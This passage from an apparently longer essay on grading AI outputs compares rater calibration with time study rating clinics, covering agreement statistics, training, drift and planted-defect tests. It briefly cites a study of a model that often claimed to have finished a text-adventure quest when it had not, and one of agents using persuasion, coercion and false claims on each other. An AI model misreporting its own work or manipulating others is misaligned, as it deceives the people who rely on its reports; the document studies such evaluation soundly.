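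Graders in two other studies answered vaguer questions. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowd workers read conversations between AI agents and marked which of four mechanisms of influence were present. They then checked model graders' findings about persuasion, coercion and false claims. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) tested a model that often claimed to have finished a quest in a text adventure when it hadn't. Two people judged whether its closing messages contained certain markers, such as describing the failed quest as meaningful or as a sacrifice.

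| Study | Judgement | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Safe, unsafe or failed | 216 | 97% | – |
| *When Patients Cut In* | Information covered | 60 | 92% | 0.83 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Named rule broken | 30 for each of three pairs | 89% | 0.76 |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Safe, unsafe or failed, borderline cases only | 40 | 85% | 0.75 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Mechanisms of influence | 53 | 68% | 0.27 |
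| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Existing findings correct | 53 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Bronder | Markers in closing messages | 28 | 68% | −0.13 |

People agreed well when they had to apply a specific rule. The annotators for *LPS-Bench* had a separate safety criterion for each case, so they didn't have to decide what counted as dangerous, and they disagreed on only six of 216 records. Crowd workers looking for manipulation in a conversation had much more to interpret, and they agreed less. But the studies also used different kinds of people and material, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the rules. A developer can write a separate criterion for each case only by knowing in advance what might go wrong.

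Even with specific rules, the two annotators in *When Patients Cut In* disagreed five times, mostly about how strictly to apply one threshold. On another check in the same study, they agreed on all 60 cases.

The crowd workers' results show why it helps to report both raw agreement and kappa. Their raw agreement rose from 68% to 76% when they checked existing findings, but kappa fell from 0.27 to 0.14. They accepted most of the findings, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. They may have accepted so many because the findings were mostly right, or because people tend to approve a conclusion that somebody has already written down, and kappa can't be used to tell which.

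In Bronder's study, the expert judge was much stricter than the other human grader, a game designer. The judge confirmed 21 of the 28 markers, and the designer confirmed 26. Three model graders were stricter, and the strictest confirmed 15. All five agreed on only nine cases.

The negative kappa exaggerates how much the two people disagreed. Bronder had given them only cases that an earlier check had flagged as positive, so they mostly said yes and would have agreed 71% of the time by chance. AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.56. The judge also had detailed conventions that the designer never saw. Bronder later gave the designer plainer rules for the nine disputed cases, and two of seven generous verdicts changed. Bronder concluded that the designer was generous by disposition and hadn't misunderstood the rules. That is plausible, but nine cases and one person are weak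 evidence.

### Comparing graders with time study observers

We can't tell whether graders of AI outputs do better than time study observers by comparing a kappa of 0.4 with a typical rating error of 9%. A pace rating has a physical meaning, since a rating of 110 instead of 100 makes the normal time 10% longer, but a score of 5 instead of 4 doesn't mean that an answer is 25% better.

Agreement coefficients also depend on how much the items differ. Suppose an observer's typical error is 9 points. If workers' true paces have a standard deviation of 13, as on Niebel's curve, the observer's reliability is 13² ÷ (13² + 9²), or 0.68. If a film deliberately includes very slow and very fast workers, raising the standard deviation to 26, reliability rises to 0.89 even though the observer is no more accurate. We therefore can't conclude from the speech raters' 0.371 that they were worse than observers,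 because we don't know what either group would have scored on material with the same spread.

Some patterns of error are easier to compare, such as differences in level, where one rater scores consistently higher than another. Among time study observers in the same company, these differences made up about 60% of the combined error variance, based on Moores's figure of 7% for level and the 1950–51 survey's 5.8% for scatter. In HealthBench, differences in leniency made up only about 4% of the disagreement, perhaps because physicians were answering yes-or-no questions about specific criteria. Bronder's two raters, who confirmed 75% and 93% of the markers, seem more like the time study observers. A developer can easily check for differences in level by having all graders score the same outputs and comparing their pass rates.

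Graders can also compress the scale, as flat observers did. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), four experts scored models' written reasoning, and on at least one criterion 88% of the ratings were the maximum. Alpha was 0.59 on one criterion and 0.51 on the other, even though all four were within a point of each other on at least 96% of the items. When nearly every score is the same, one person who uses the scale differently can change alpha a lot. Leaving out the expert who agreed least with the others raised the lower alpha to 0.68.

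When graders give nearly all outputs high scores, they may be failing to distinguish good reasoning from bad, or the reasoning may really have been good. Raw agreement can't show which, because two graders who give everything a 5 agree perfectly in either case.

There is less evidence on whether graders agree less about unfamiliar material. The time study analysts whom Das and colleagues tested did better on familiar work. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and on average the most common specialty covered only 42% of those cases, so they could easily have missed a real effect. GDPval didn't test this either, because all its graders came from the occupation whose work they judged. A direct test would have cardiologists and dermatologists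 grade the same answers about hearts and skin.

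## Does calibration make raters accurate, or only alike?

Raters who compare their scores with one another's tend to start scoring alike. To become accurate, they have to compare their scores with a reference that somebody else has established, and they can only be as accurate as that reference. Time study engineers used films for this. Psychologists later tested in experiments which kinds of training make people better at rating employees, and researchers who grade AI outputs now use parts of both approaches.

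### How a rating clinic worked

Engineers often called their training sessions rating clinics. The trainer demonstrated the normal pace on a simple task, then projected short films of people working at various paces. Each observer wrote down a rating for every film before hearing anyone else's. The trainer then read out the reference ratings, and the observers plotted their own ratings against them. They discussed the films they had misjudged, rated more films, and returned at intervals for retests.

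The graph showed serious errors that an average can hide. A flat observer who rates slow workers 12 points too high and fast workers 12 points too low has an average error of zero, but those ratings form a line on the graph that is too shallow. The graph also showed level error and scatter.

*The Principles of Work Study* recommends collecting ratings from as many observers as possible, because rating is subjective, and compares this to repeating a titration in a laboratory. Averaging repeated titrations reduces random error, but a chemist can also detect a badly marked burette by titrating a solution of known strength. Observers needed a similar known standard to check their ratings against.

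The Society for Advancement of Management issued a set of films for this purpose in 1950. According to the film archive Periscope Film, the set showed 24 operations, three on each of eight reels. The sixth reel is silent and includes someone moving marbles into a box. London's Screen Archives lists *A Time Study Rating Film* (1953), a silent British film made to train staff in the same skill.

### What a film can settle

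The Society's films carried an instruction to project them at exactly 960 frames a minute, or 16 a second. At 1,000 frames a minute, every worker would look about 4% faster, which is most of the 5% error that engineers were willing to accept. At 24 frames a second, the usual speed for sound film, a worker filmed at a pace of 100 would appear to work at 150.

If films are projected at the right speed, a trainer can use a watch to measure the ratio between two paces of the same job, without relying on anyone's opinion of the worker. Suppose a worker packs a box in 0.50 minutes in one film and 0.40 minutes in another, using the same method. The second pace is 25% faster, so an observer who rates the two films 100 and 115 has understated the difference.

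The trainer could also create a second pace by changing the projector speed. *Applied Motion Study*, by Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, describes using film to watch a worker at practically any speed. This makes the ratio between the two paces exact, but fast and slow movements follow different paths, so a speeded-up film of a slow worker doesn't show how that person would move when working faster. Filming the worker at several real paces avoids this problem, as long as somebody checks that the worker's method stayed the same.

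Timing the films can't establish which pace should count as 100. If the 0.50-minute performance is rated 100, the faster one is 125, but if it is rated 80, the faster one is 100. Engineers chose the standard by pooling their opinions, as they did when raters across the United States judged the Society's films. Pooling left in any bias the profession shared. A clinic could therefore use the measured times to correct an observer's slope, but could correct the observer's level only against other engineers' judgement.

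If the set of films is small, a good retest result might show memory rather than skill, because an observer who has seen operation P several times may remember its rating. A fair test needs films the observer hasn't seen.

Skill at rating films may not carry over to the shop floor either. Sakuma found that people rate work on a screen much as they rate it directly, but this doesn't show that practice with a screen improves direct ratings. *The effects of video observational training on video and live observational proficiency* tested that kind of transfer for observation skills in general. Training with video improved people's observation of video, and the improvement was still there about ten days later, but their observation of live performances didn't improve significantly. Transfer is less of a problem for graders of written AI outputs, because a practice answer can look exactly like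 the answers they grade at work.

### Why warning raters about errors didn't help

For decades, psychologists trained raters by defining rating errors and telling raters to avoid them. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) traces this kind of training back to the 1940s. One error was halo, in which a general impression of somebody affects every score, so that a likeable employee gets high marks for punctuality too. Another was leniency, which means scoring everybody too high.

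The training reduced the errors that psychologists measured. In a 1975 workshop, raters scored videotaped performances and learned how prone they were to each error, and the benefits lasted six months. Trainers assumed that raters who made fewer of these errors were more accurate. By Stamoulis's count, only three published studies had checked this before 1981. None found an improvement in accuracy, and in some cases accuracy fell.

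In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (1983), Pulakos tested whether training makes raters more accurate. The study randomly assigned 108 people to training in avoiding rating errors, training in accuracy, both, or neither. They then rated videotaped performances, and Pulakos compared their ratings with reference scores. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who received both kinds of training were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

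A likely explanation is that error training teaches raters what a good set of scores should look like, and they adjust their scores to match. Suppose an employee deserves a 4 in each of planning, writing and teamwork. A rater gives those scores, then learns that identical scores are a sign of halo and changes them to 5, 4 and 3. The statistical measure of halo has improved, but two of the three scores are now wrong. Some employees are good at everything, and some groups deserve high marks.

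Pulakos's accuracy training instead made people familiar with the rating scale and directed their attention to the behaviour they would judge. The idea came partly from experiments on attention. In one, people heard a different list in each ear. They had to listen to one list but tap the desk whenever they heard a letter in either. They caught about 80% of the letters in the ear they were listening to and about 23% in the other. Pulakos acknowledged that hearing a letter is much simpler than judging somebody's work. The effects of training also varied with the aspect of performance being rated, so a good result on one aspect doesn't show that a programme will work for everything on a form.

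Instructions to graders of AI outputs, such as "Don't favour long answers", often resemble error training because they name a bias to avoid. A grader who applies this one too strictly may mark down an answer that needed its length. It would be closer to accuracy training to show the grader one long answer that deserved a 5 and another that earned a 2 for padding, with the reasons for each. The evidence for preferring examples comes from employee ratings, but graders of AI outputs face much the same risk of overcorrecting.

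### Teaching a shared standard

Psychologists developed accuracy training into frame-of-reference training, in which raters replace their private standards with the organisation's. As Stamoulis describes it, the trainer defines what raters have to judge, explains what behaviour counts as good, average and poor, has the raters practise, and tells them the correct scores and why those scores are correct.

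Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, compared this method with two alternatives. They divided 99 students into three groups. One group had only half an hour of basic instructions. Another had three and a half hours of frame-of-reference training. The third had similar training but also heard an expert think aloud while judging a performance. The next day, the students rated seven people in videotaped role plays on how well each person analysed a problem, solved it and showed sensitivity.

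Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings. Hearing the expert think aloud helped raters miss less of what people did, but didn't make their ratings as accurate. Noticing what people did and rating it seem to be partly separate skills.

Surprisingly, students who practised on three role plays were no more accurate than those who practised on one or none. Feedback may still help, because the comparison included students with only basic instructions, who practised without hearing the correct scores. Those with frame-of-reference training had already seen one demonstration scored and explained, even if they had no further practice. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from the first well-explained example. But the experiment had only 11 students for each combination of training and practice, so it could have missed a modest benefit from more practice.

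Stamoulis also found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy and reliability. The psychologist Lee Cronbach had divided accuracy into four parts, and the training improved three of them: how well a rater distinguishes between people, between aspects of performance, and between each person's strengths and weaknesses. It did not improve the fourth, elevation, which is close to what time study engineers would call level error. Frame-of-reference training did improve elevation in the experiment with the 99 students, so the evidence on level is mixed.

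Stamoulis had expected the training to help mainly people with unusual standards, since the others already knew what the organisation wanted, but the accuracy results didn't show this. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that training only the graders who disagree with everyone else is enough.

Numerous studies have found that the method improves accuracy, according to Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, which cites a 1994 review by Woehr and Huffcutt. The paper also reports that halo, leniency and similar "errors" are only weakly related to inaccuracy, and that raters who show more of them are sometimes more accurate.

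Training every rater is expensive, so Hoffman and colleagues tried putting the definitions and examples of good and poor behaviour on the rating form itself. In a laboratory experiment, people using this form were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as people who received the full training. This is encouraging for developers who employ hundreds of graders for short periods, because adding scored examples to a rubric costs much less than running a course.

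However, most of these results depend on experts' scores. Researchers usually film or write a performance, ask experts to score it, and treat the result as the true score. They then teach one group of raters a standard like the experts' and find that this group scores more like the experts. That is an achievement, because the raters have to apply the standard to performances they haven't seen. But if the experts overvalue confident speech, successful training will pass that mistake on. Cotten (2004), in *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes*, found that trained raters' own mental pictures of performance changed more than a control group's. Training could presumably shift people towards a bad standard as well as a good one.

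Pulakos chose the intended scores before making the videotapes, which was a partial safeguard. When a performer follows a script written to show mediocre performance, the reference score doesn't depend entirely on what experts think of the tape.

### Does a good rater stay good on another job?

A firm that certified an observer on the Society's films would have wanted to know whether the observer would also rate other work accurately. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, studied this question with videotapes of people doing two different jobs. Fourteen experts scored the tapes and agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97. Borman used their average scores as the reference for measuring how accurately 146 college students rated the same tapes.

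The students' accuracy on the two jobs had a correlation of 0.46. If a student was one standard deviation better than average at rating one job, we would expect them to be a bit less than half a standard deviation better than average at rating the other. Testing people on one kind of work therefore helps in choosing raters for another, but many who rate the first kind well will be ordinary at rating the second.

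Leniency carried over even less well. Students who were lenient on one performance in a job tended to be lenient on others in that job, but Borman found no consistency between jobs. A correction for a grader's leniency on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another. Suppose a grader scores coding answers 0.4 points above the reference on average, and a developer subtracts 0.4 from all of that grader's scores. If the grader is strict about medical advice, the correction will make those scores worse. A developer should test graders separately on each kind of task, or at least check a few kinds before applying one correction to all of them.

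### How current researchers calibrate graders

Some researchers still follow nearly the whole routine of a rating clinic. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model's scores of kindergarten teaching in Hong Kong with human scores. Eight raters took a two-day course with a certified trainer. Each independently scored the same five classroom videos, received individual feedback, and discussed the scores with the trainer, then did the same with five more videos. Two randomly chosen raters then scored each of the remaining 77 videos.

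The human raters' weighted kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. That is good agreement for such a complicated judgement, but without a figure from before the training we can't tell how much of it came from calibration. The kappas may also overstate how well the raters could tell better classrooms from worse ones. The AI model's overall weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.68, but its correlations with them on the ten separate aspects of teaching ranged from only 0.03 to 0.44. Nearly every classroom scored high for the absence of hostility and most scored low for developing concepts. A rater who knows this pattern can agree fairly well overall without being able to tell which classroom is better. The human kappas were based on the same ten aspects, so some of the raters' agreement may also come from this pattern.

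A much smaller check of agreement can leave a great deal uncertain. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared AI systems with human interpreters working from English into Chinese. Two expert raters practised on benchmark samples to agree on how to classify errors and rate their severity. They then independently scored five human performances, with intraclass correlations of 0.97 for accuracy of meaning and 0.93 for the quality of the Chinese.

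Those figures are high, but the 95% confidence interval for agreement on the quality of the Chinese ran from 0.27 to 0.99, which Ding describes as anything from poor to excellent. By a standard approximation, 30 performances would have narrowed the interval to roughly 0.85 to 0.96, assuming neither rater was consistently stricter.

The two experts scored everything else together and settled differences by discussion. They scored 124 outputs this way, from 26 interpreters and five AI systems on four texts each. Joint scoring can catch slips, since one rater may hear an omission the other missed. But it leaves only one score for each output, so nobody can measure how often the raters would have disagreed or whether one usually gave way. If each had written down a score before the discussion, Ding could have measured agreement on all 124 outputs and still had the benefits of discussion.

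A third example shows how quickly agreement can improve. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on factual questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers scored the replies for correctness and for how certain they sounded. Their kappa for certainty was 0.498. After they re-read the definitions and scored the replies again, it rose to 1.0, with no disagreements on 359 replies.

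The scale had three levels: "hedged" for phrases such as "I think", "qualified" for words such as "likely", and "assertive" for words such as "definitely". The definition of "qualified" was easy to get wrong because it also covered plain statements with none of these words. If one rater had been marking plain statements as "assertive", re-reading the definition would have removed many disagreements at once.

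The improvement shows that two people could apply the definitions the same way to those replies. It doesn't show that they would agree perfectly on new ones, because they re-scored replies they had already seen. It also doesn't show that the definitions match how certain a reply sounds to a user. "He was an Apache chief" would probably sound quite certain to most people, but both raters now had to call it qualified. That choice matters less for Sadi and colleagues' conclusions, because they mostly compared hedged replies with all the others.

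### When raters agree on the same mistake

The two raters also made the same mistake. Under the rubric, a reply that only asked for the missing information counted as an abstention, neither correct nor incorrect, but the raters labelled most such replies incorrect. In the sample they both scored, both marked all 19 of these replies incorrect.

The raters' agreement on correctness didn't reveal this. They agreed on 111 of 120 replies, with a kappa of 0.853, but about one in six of those agreed labels was one of the 19 mistakes. The raters had gone back to the definitions because their kappa on certainty was poor. They had no such reason to recheck correctness, where kappa was good, and a procedure that re-examines only disagreements can't find an error that everybody makes.

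Sadi and colleagues found the problem by checking the labels against the rubric before their final analysis. They reviewed 468 replies that contained a request for clarification or a refusal, with an AI model helping to flag candidates, and changed 247 labels, about 17% of all the factual replies.

The change affected the main result. When the questions lacked key information, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, and 52% of the answers they did give were wrong. If all those requests and refusals had stayed in the data as wrong answers, the error rate would have been about 68%. The models would also have seemed almost never to ask for clarification, which was often their best response.

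Somebody had to compare the labels with the rubric. Using the other rater's labels wouldn't have helped, because they contained the same mistake, and neither would having both raters score every reply, as the researchers had originally planned.

Discussion can make a shared mistake harder to notice. Suppose five graders score an answer 104, 108, 110, 112 and 116 on a scale where an independent reference puts it at 100. They talk it over and all settle on 110. Their typical error follows from

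mean squared error = (average error)² + (spread of the scores)²

Before the discussion, the average error was 10 points and the standard deviation of the scores was 4, so the typical error was √(10² + 4²), or 10.8 points. The discussion eliminated the disagreement but reduced the typical error only to 10 points, and the grader who originally gave 104 moved further from the reference.

Discussion works better than a rule against conferring when it brings out a fact that some graders missed, because they can then correct their error. The scores alone don't show whether graders converged because somebody pointed out a fact or because they wanted to agree. Developers can learn more by recording each grader's first score, final score and reason for any change, and by including some answers with a reference score that the graders don't know.

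Anyone calibrating graders should also check some of the answers on which every grader agreed. If 17% of the agreed labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain at least one mistake about 98% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 33%. A small sample is therefore good for finding a common misunderstanding but not a rare one. The checker should work from the rubric and the facts, because someone trained by the same supervisor may have learned the same mistake. Answers with deliberately planted defects can be a firmer check than another opinion.

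### Drift and retesting

Raters who start out well calibrated may not stay that way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes an experiment in which 168 people rated ten stories, one a day. The order was random, so the later stories weren't better on average, but people tended to rate each successive story more favourably. They said rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable. They didn't believe they had become more generous, so asking graders whether their standards have changed is unlikely to reveal this kind of drift.

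The researchers say the effect may be small, but it appeared in different settings. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that they also studied college course grades. For a developer, even a small drift matters when two models score close together. If graders score model A in the first week and model B in the fourth, and drift raises their scores by 0.2 points in between, model B's score will be 0.2 points too high compared with model A's. Mixing the two models' answers in random order makes the comparison fair, though it doesn't stop both averages from rising.

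Raters' standards may also shift with the work they have just seen. Peter Yeates and colleagues studied doctors who judged recently qualified colleagues, and suspected that raters compare each trainee with others they have seen recently rather than with a fixed level of competence. In Medical Xpress' *Bias may exist in rating of medical trainees* (2012), they say that neither training nor new rating scales had reduced the large differences between raters. Graders of AI outputs could be especially vulnerable because models improve quickly. An answer that impressed people last year may look mediocre beside this year's, and if graders' expectations rise as fast as the models improve, the scores will show no progress.

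A developer can detect both kinds of drift by putting old answers back into the queue without telling the graders. If graders now score those answers higher or lower than before, their standard has changed. Ding did something similar for a different reason, mixing 20 transcripts of human interpreters' performances with the AI systems' outputs. The two experts had already scored those performances from audio, and their new scores were close to the old ones. This suggests that the pair scored consistently, but the comparison couldn't reveal a mistake they made both times.

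Retesting a grader for drift can take dozens of answers. If a grader's scores on a five-point scale have a random error of half a point, the difference between two scores for the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points. To detect a drift of 0.2 points at the usual standard of two standard errors, the grader has to re-score about 50 answers. With ten answers, only a drift of about 0.45 points or more would be detectable. A developer can pool results from several graders to detect a drift they share, but needs about 50 answers from each grader to detect one grader's drift.

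The evidence doesn't show how often to retest raters. Some benefits of training were still present after ten days in the video study and after six months in the 1975 workshop, but the workshop measured rating errors rather than accuracy. Fong and colleagues cite earlier research in which tired classroom observers became less precise, and say that large projects need continual recalibration. They had two raters score each video, which can reveal when one rater has drifted away from the rest. If all the raters drift together, they will still agree, and only answers with fixed reference scores will reveal the change.

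## Can graders of AI outputs be tested on known differences?

Putting old answers back in the queue shows whether a grader's standard has moved, but not whether the grader can tell a better answer from a worse one. Trainers could test this in time study observers with rating films, because they could use a watch to confirm that one performance was 25% faster than another. The nearest equivalent for AI outputs is to plant an error in a copy of an answer and see how much a grader's score drops. This test is weaker than a film because the size of the difference is a matter of opinion, even though whoever planted the error knows which version is worse.

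### Running a planted-defect test

The developer first needs outputs without serious errors, and these can be hard to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise other models' answers and ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human grader had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, other people reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered its rating. An original with such a problem spoils the comparison, because a planted error may not make it much worse.

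Someone then adds defects to copies of each output, changing as little else as possible. A second expert confirms that each defect is real and agrees on how serious it is. A reference panel scores every version without knowing which ones contain added defects.

Next, the developer mixes the versions into the graders' ordinary work, keeping copies of the same answer well apart because a grader who remembers the clean version can spot the change without judging the answer. The clean versions have to be included too, because a grader who marks everything down would otherwise seem to catch every error. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions to test model graders. A catch counted only if the grader flagged the faulty step and accepted the same step in its original form.

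The developer can then plot each grader's scores against the panel's to estimate slope and scatter, and show the grader which errors they missed and why those errors matter. The retest should use new outputs and defects.

### A worked example

Suppose the panel and one grader give these average scores out of 10 to many outputs, each in three versions.

| Serious errors | Panel | Grader |
|---|---|---|
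| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The panel's score falls by 3.0 points between the clean version and the worst one, and the grader's falls by 1.2, so the grader's slope is 0.4 of the panel's (1.2 ÷ 3.0). If the pass mark is 7, the panel passes only the clean version, but the grader also passes the one with a serious error.

A grader could produce these averages in two ways. The grader may notice every error but take off only 0.6 points each time, or may take off the full 1.5 points but notice only 40% of the errors, which also averages 0.6 points per error. The individual scores distinguish the two cases, because the first grader's scores fall a little every time, while the second grader's either fall a lot or don't change. The first grader needs practice with the scale, and the second needs more time or more knowledge of the subject.

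A reliable estimate takes a lot of grading. If the grader's scatter is one point, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = 1 ÷ √(4.5 × number of outputs)

where 4.5 comes from the spread of the panel's three scores (1.5² + 0² + 1.5²). With ten outputs, or 30 scores, the standard error is about 0.15, so the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. With 40 outputs the range narrows to about 0.25 to 0.55. If test items make up a fifth of a grader's work, those 120 scores will arrive only after the grader has scored 600 items.

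The developer could try to correct the scores by arithmetic instead of retraining the grader. Dividing each drop below 8.0 by 0.4 turns 7.4 into 6.5 and 6.8 into 5.0, which match the panel's scores. But it also magnifies the grader's random errors, turning half a point into 1.25 points. And if the grader misses mistakes in an output and scores it 8.0, no arithmetic can recover those mistakes from the score.

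Testing a grader on known differences can't show where the pass mark should be. Suppose a second panel scores every answer one point lower than the first, at 7.0, 5.5 and 4.0. The grader's slope is 0.4 compared with either panel. But if the pass mark is 6, the first panel passes an answer with one serious error and the second fails it. The test can't show which panel is right, just as timing two films couldn't show which pace should count as 100. Someone has to decide how many serious errors users should have to tolerate.

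With films, timing the work with a watch at least settled the slope. With AI outputs, the panel's drop of 1.5 points per error is also a judgement. If a third panel took off only 0.6 points, the same grader would have a perfect slope of 1. Without relying on a panel's scores, the test can establish only whether the grader notices the error and scores the flawed version lower.

### Damaged recordings of a voice agent

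*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Salesforce, used planted defects to test people who graded recorded calls with an AI voice agent. The team took ten good recordings and made six copies of each, each damaged in a different way, such as by adding noise, inserting silence or clipping the loudest parts of the sound. Three of the 60 copies failed to render, and the team mixed the other 57 with 152 ordinary conversations. Three raters scored all 209 on eight qualities from 1 to 5 without knowing which were damaged. Beforehand, the raters had scored five calls separately and then met to discuss their disagreements.

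The average correlation between two raters' scores for audio clarity was 0.47 across all the recordings, but only 0.07 without the damaged copies. So the raters could hear damage, but they barely agreed about which ordinary calls were clearer than others. One reason is that the ordinary calls differed little in clarity. They averaged 4.59 out of 5, whereas the damaged copies must have averaged about 3.6 to produce the overall average of 4.33. A developer who reported only the 0.47 would overstate how well the raters agreed on ordinary calls, so results on planted items are best reported separately.

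The raters' average scores also remained far apart after their calibration meeting. On audio clarity, one rater averaged 3.66 and another 4.78 for the same recordings.

Sayyad and colleagues tested whether scores dropped by at least a point when a recording was damaged, but they didn't estimate each rater's slope. Each damaged copy had only one kind of defect. Estimating a slope would require copies with the same defect at several severities, such as slight, moderate and severe clipping.

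### Planted bugs in code and research

OpenAI's critic project planted defects on a larger scale. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as though they had caught it in a review. They were supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the critic models did. The selection of bugs can't explain this gap, since it put the models at a disadvantage.

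McAleese and colleagues mainly blamed the shortness of the contractors' reviews, then their unfamiliarity with things such as particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. They also found that contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug that the critiques should have caught.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contains a design from a published machine learning paper and a copy with one planted methodological flaw. AI models wrote the flawed copies, and the median edit changed only 2% of the text. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and the researchers estimated from these reviews that 86% of the benchmark's flaws were valid. For most of the flaws they rejected, the reviewers agreed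 that the edit had changed the experiment but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse.

If a developer assumes that every planted flaw should lower the score by 1.5 points, but 14% of them aren't flaws, a perfect grader will deduct only 1.29 points on average, and the measured slope will seem slightly flat. Picking the hardest items makes the problem worse. Reviewers found the flaw valid in only 66% of the pairs that three leading models had all failed, compared with 93% of the pairs on which at least two of the models had succeeded. A developer who keeps the items that graders most often get wrong will therefore keep some on which the graders were right.

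Reviewers can agree more easily on blatant errors. For *FLAWS* (2025), AI models inserted errors that undermined the claims of scientific papers, and two people checked a sample. They accepted all 29 errors from one model and 28 of 29 from another.

Ebadian and colleagues found that every model they tested was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored the two designs separately than when it chose between them. If the same is true of people, a test that shows both versions side by side will overstate the accuracy of graders who normally see one answer at a time.

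A smaller experiment shows how little some model graders react to errors. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) made seven copies of one project, each with a different planted error. The clean project averaged 95%. A copy whose report described an adjustment that was no longer in its model averaged 90%, and a copy that presented an association as cause and effect averaged 93%. One grader gave all three 100%, so its marks were no help in finding either error. Only invented data lowered the mark substantially. Without a reference panel, we can't say how much each error should have lowered the mark.

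### Hidden checks on paid graders

Projects that pay people to label data often hide test items among the real ones. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of the questions each person judged had known answers. The system alerted people when they got one wrong, and the researchers removed anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20%. The instructions for *MTQE.en-he* (2026), a project on English-to-Hebrew translation, tell graders that the translations they grade include some high-quality human ones and some synthetic ones with obvious errors.

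For *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), Haq, Castilho and Graham hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to score German-to-English translations from 0 to 100. About 20 items in each batch of 100 were exact repeats or copies damaged by swapping in random words. To pass this check, a worker's scores had to drop significantly more on the damaged copies than they changed on the repeats. Only 42 of 225 workers passed when they read the translations, and 48 of 242 when they listened to them.

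This test compares a worker's slope with the worker's scatter, so it catches people who click at random, but a flat grader with steady scores can pass. Haq and colleagues partly dealt with this by standardising the scores, subtracting each worker's average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. Provided everyone graded work of similar quality, this removes differences in how high workers score on average and stretches a flat grader's scores. If one worker got better translations than another, it also removes real differences.

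Passing didn't make workers good judges of translation, either. Their combined scores ranked a human translation last, below the machine systems. The researchers suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations that stay close to the reference in front of them. Workers can pass by noticing random words in a sentence, which takes attention but not the skill needed to recognise a good free translation.

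Graders who choose between two chatbot answers are harder to test, because reasonable people may prefer different ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They used a model trained on human preferences to find pairs with a clear winner. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". But pairs with a clear winner are also easy to judge, so they test effort more than the ability to judge close cases.

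Another option is to check graders' reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a dataset of preferences between AI responses, asked annotators to explain 28% of their choices in the main phase and audited the explanations. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality or performance checks. Checking reasons allows for differences of taste, though it may favour people who write well.

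### Pace is one quantity, but quality is several

Time study observers could compare any two performances of the same job in minutes. Graders of AI outputs have no common unit for a false statement, a missing warning and a rude tone, so somebody has to choose how much each one counts. For example, a standard formula for grading translations counts a major error as 5 points and a minor one as 1.

Like the weights in a rubric, the points given to errors can change which translator ranks first. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in English-to-Russian translations and score each translation for accuracy and fluency. The human translation came narrowly first of eight when the accuracy and fluency scores were averaged, but third, behind two AI systems, when errors were counted at 5 points or 1 point each.

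A grader's slope therefore depends on both the defect and the question. In the voice-agent study, clipping lowered the human raters' average clarity score by at least a point on all eight recordings analysed, but did not lower their average score for natural-sounding speech by that much on any of them. A developer who looked only at the naturalness scores would think the raters couldn't hear clipping. A Gemini model showed the opposite pattern, giving lower scores for naturalness on four recordings and for clarity on none. Eight recordings are too few for a precise comparison, but they show that a developer needs a separate slope for each important combination of defect and question.

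In an earlier experiment for *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write several versions of answers to 40 general questions, some with planted errors, and edited them where necessary. Crowd workers and a separate group of experts, who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, had to judge each pair of answers with a single overall choice. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

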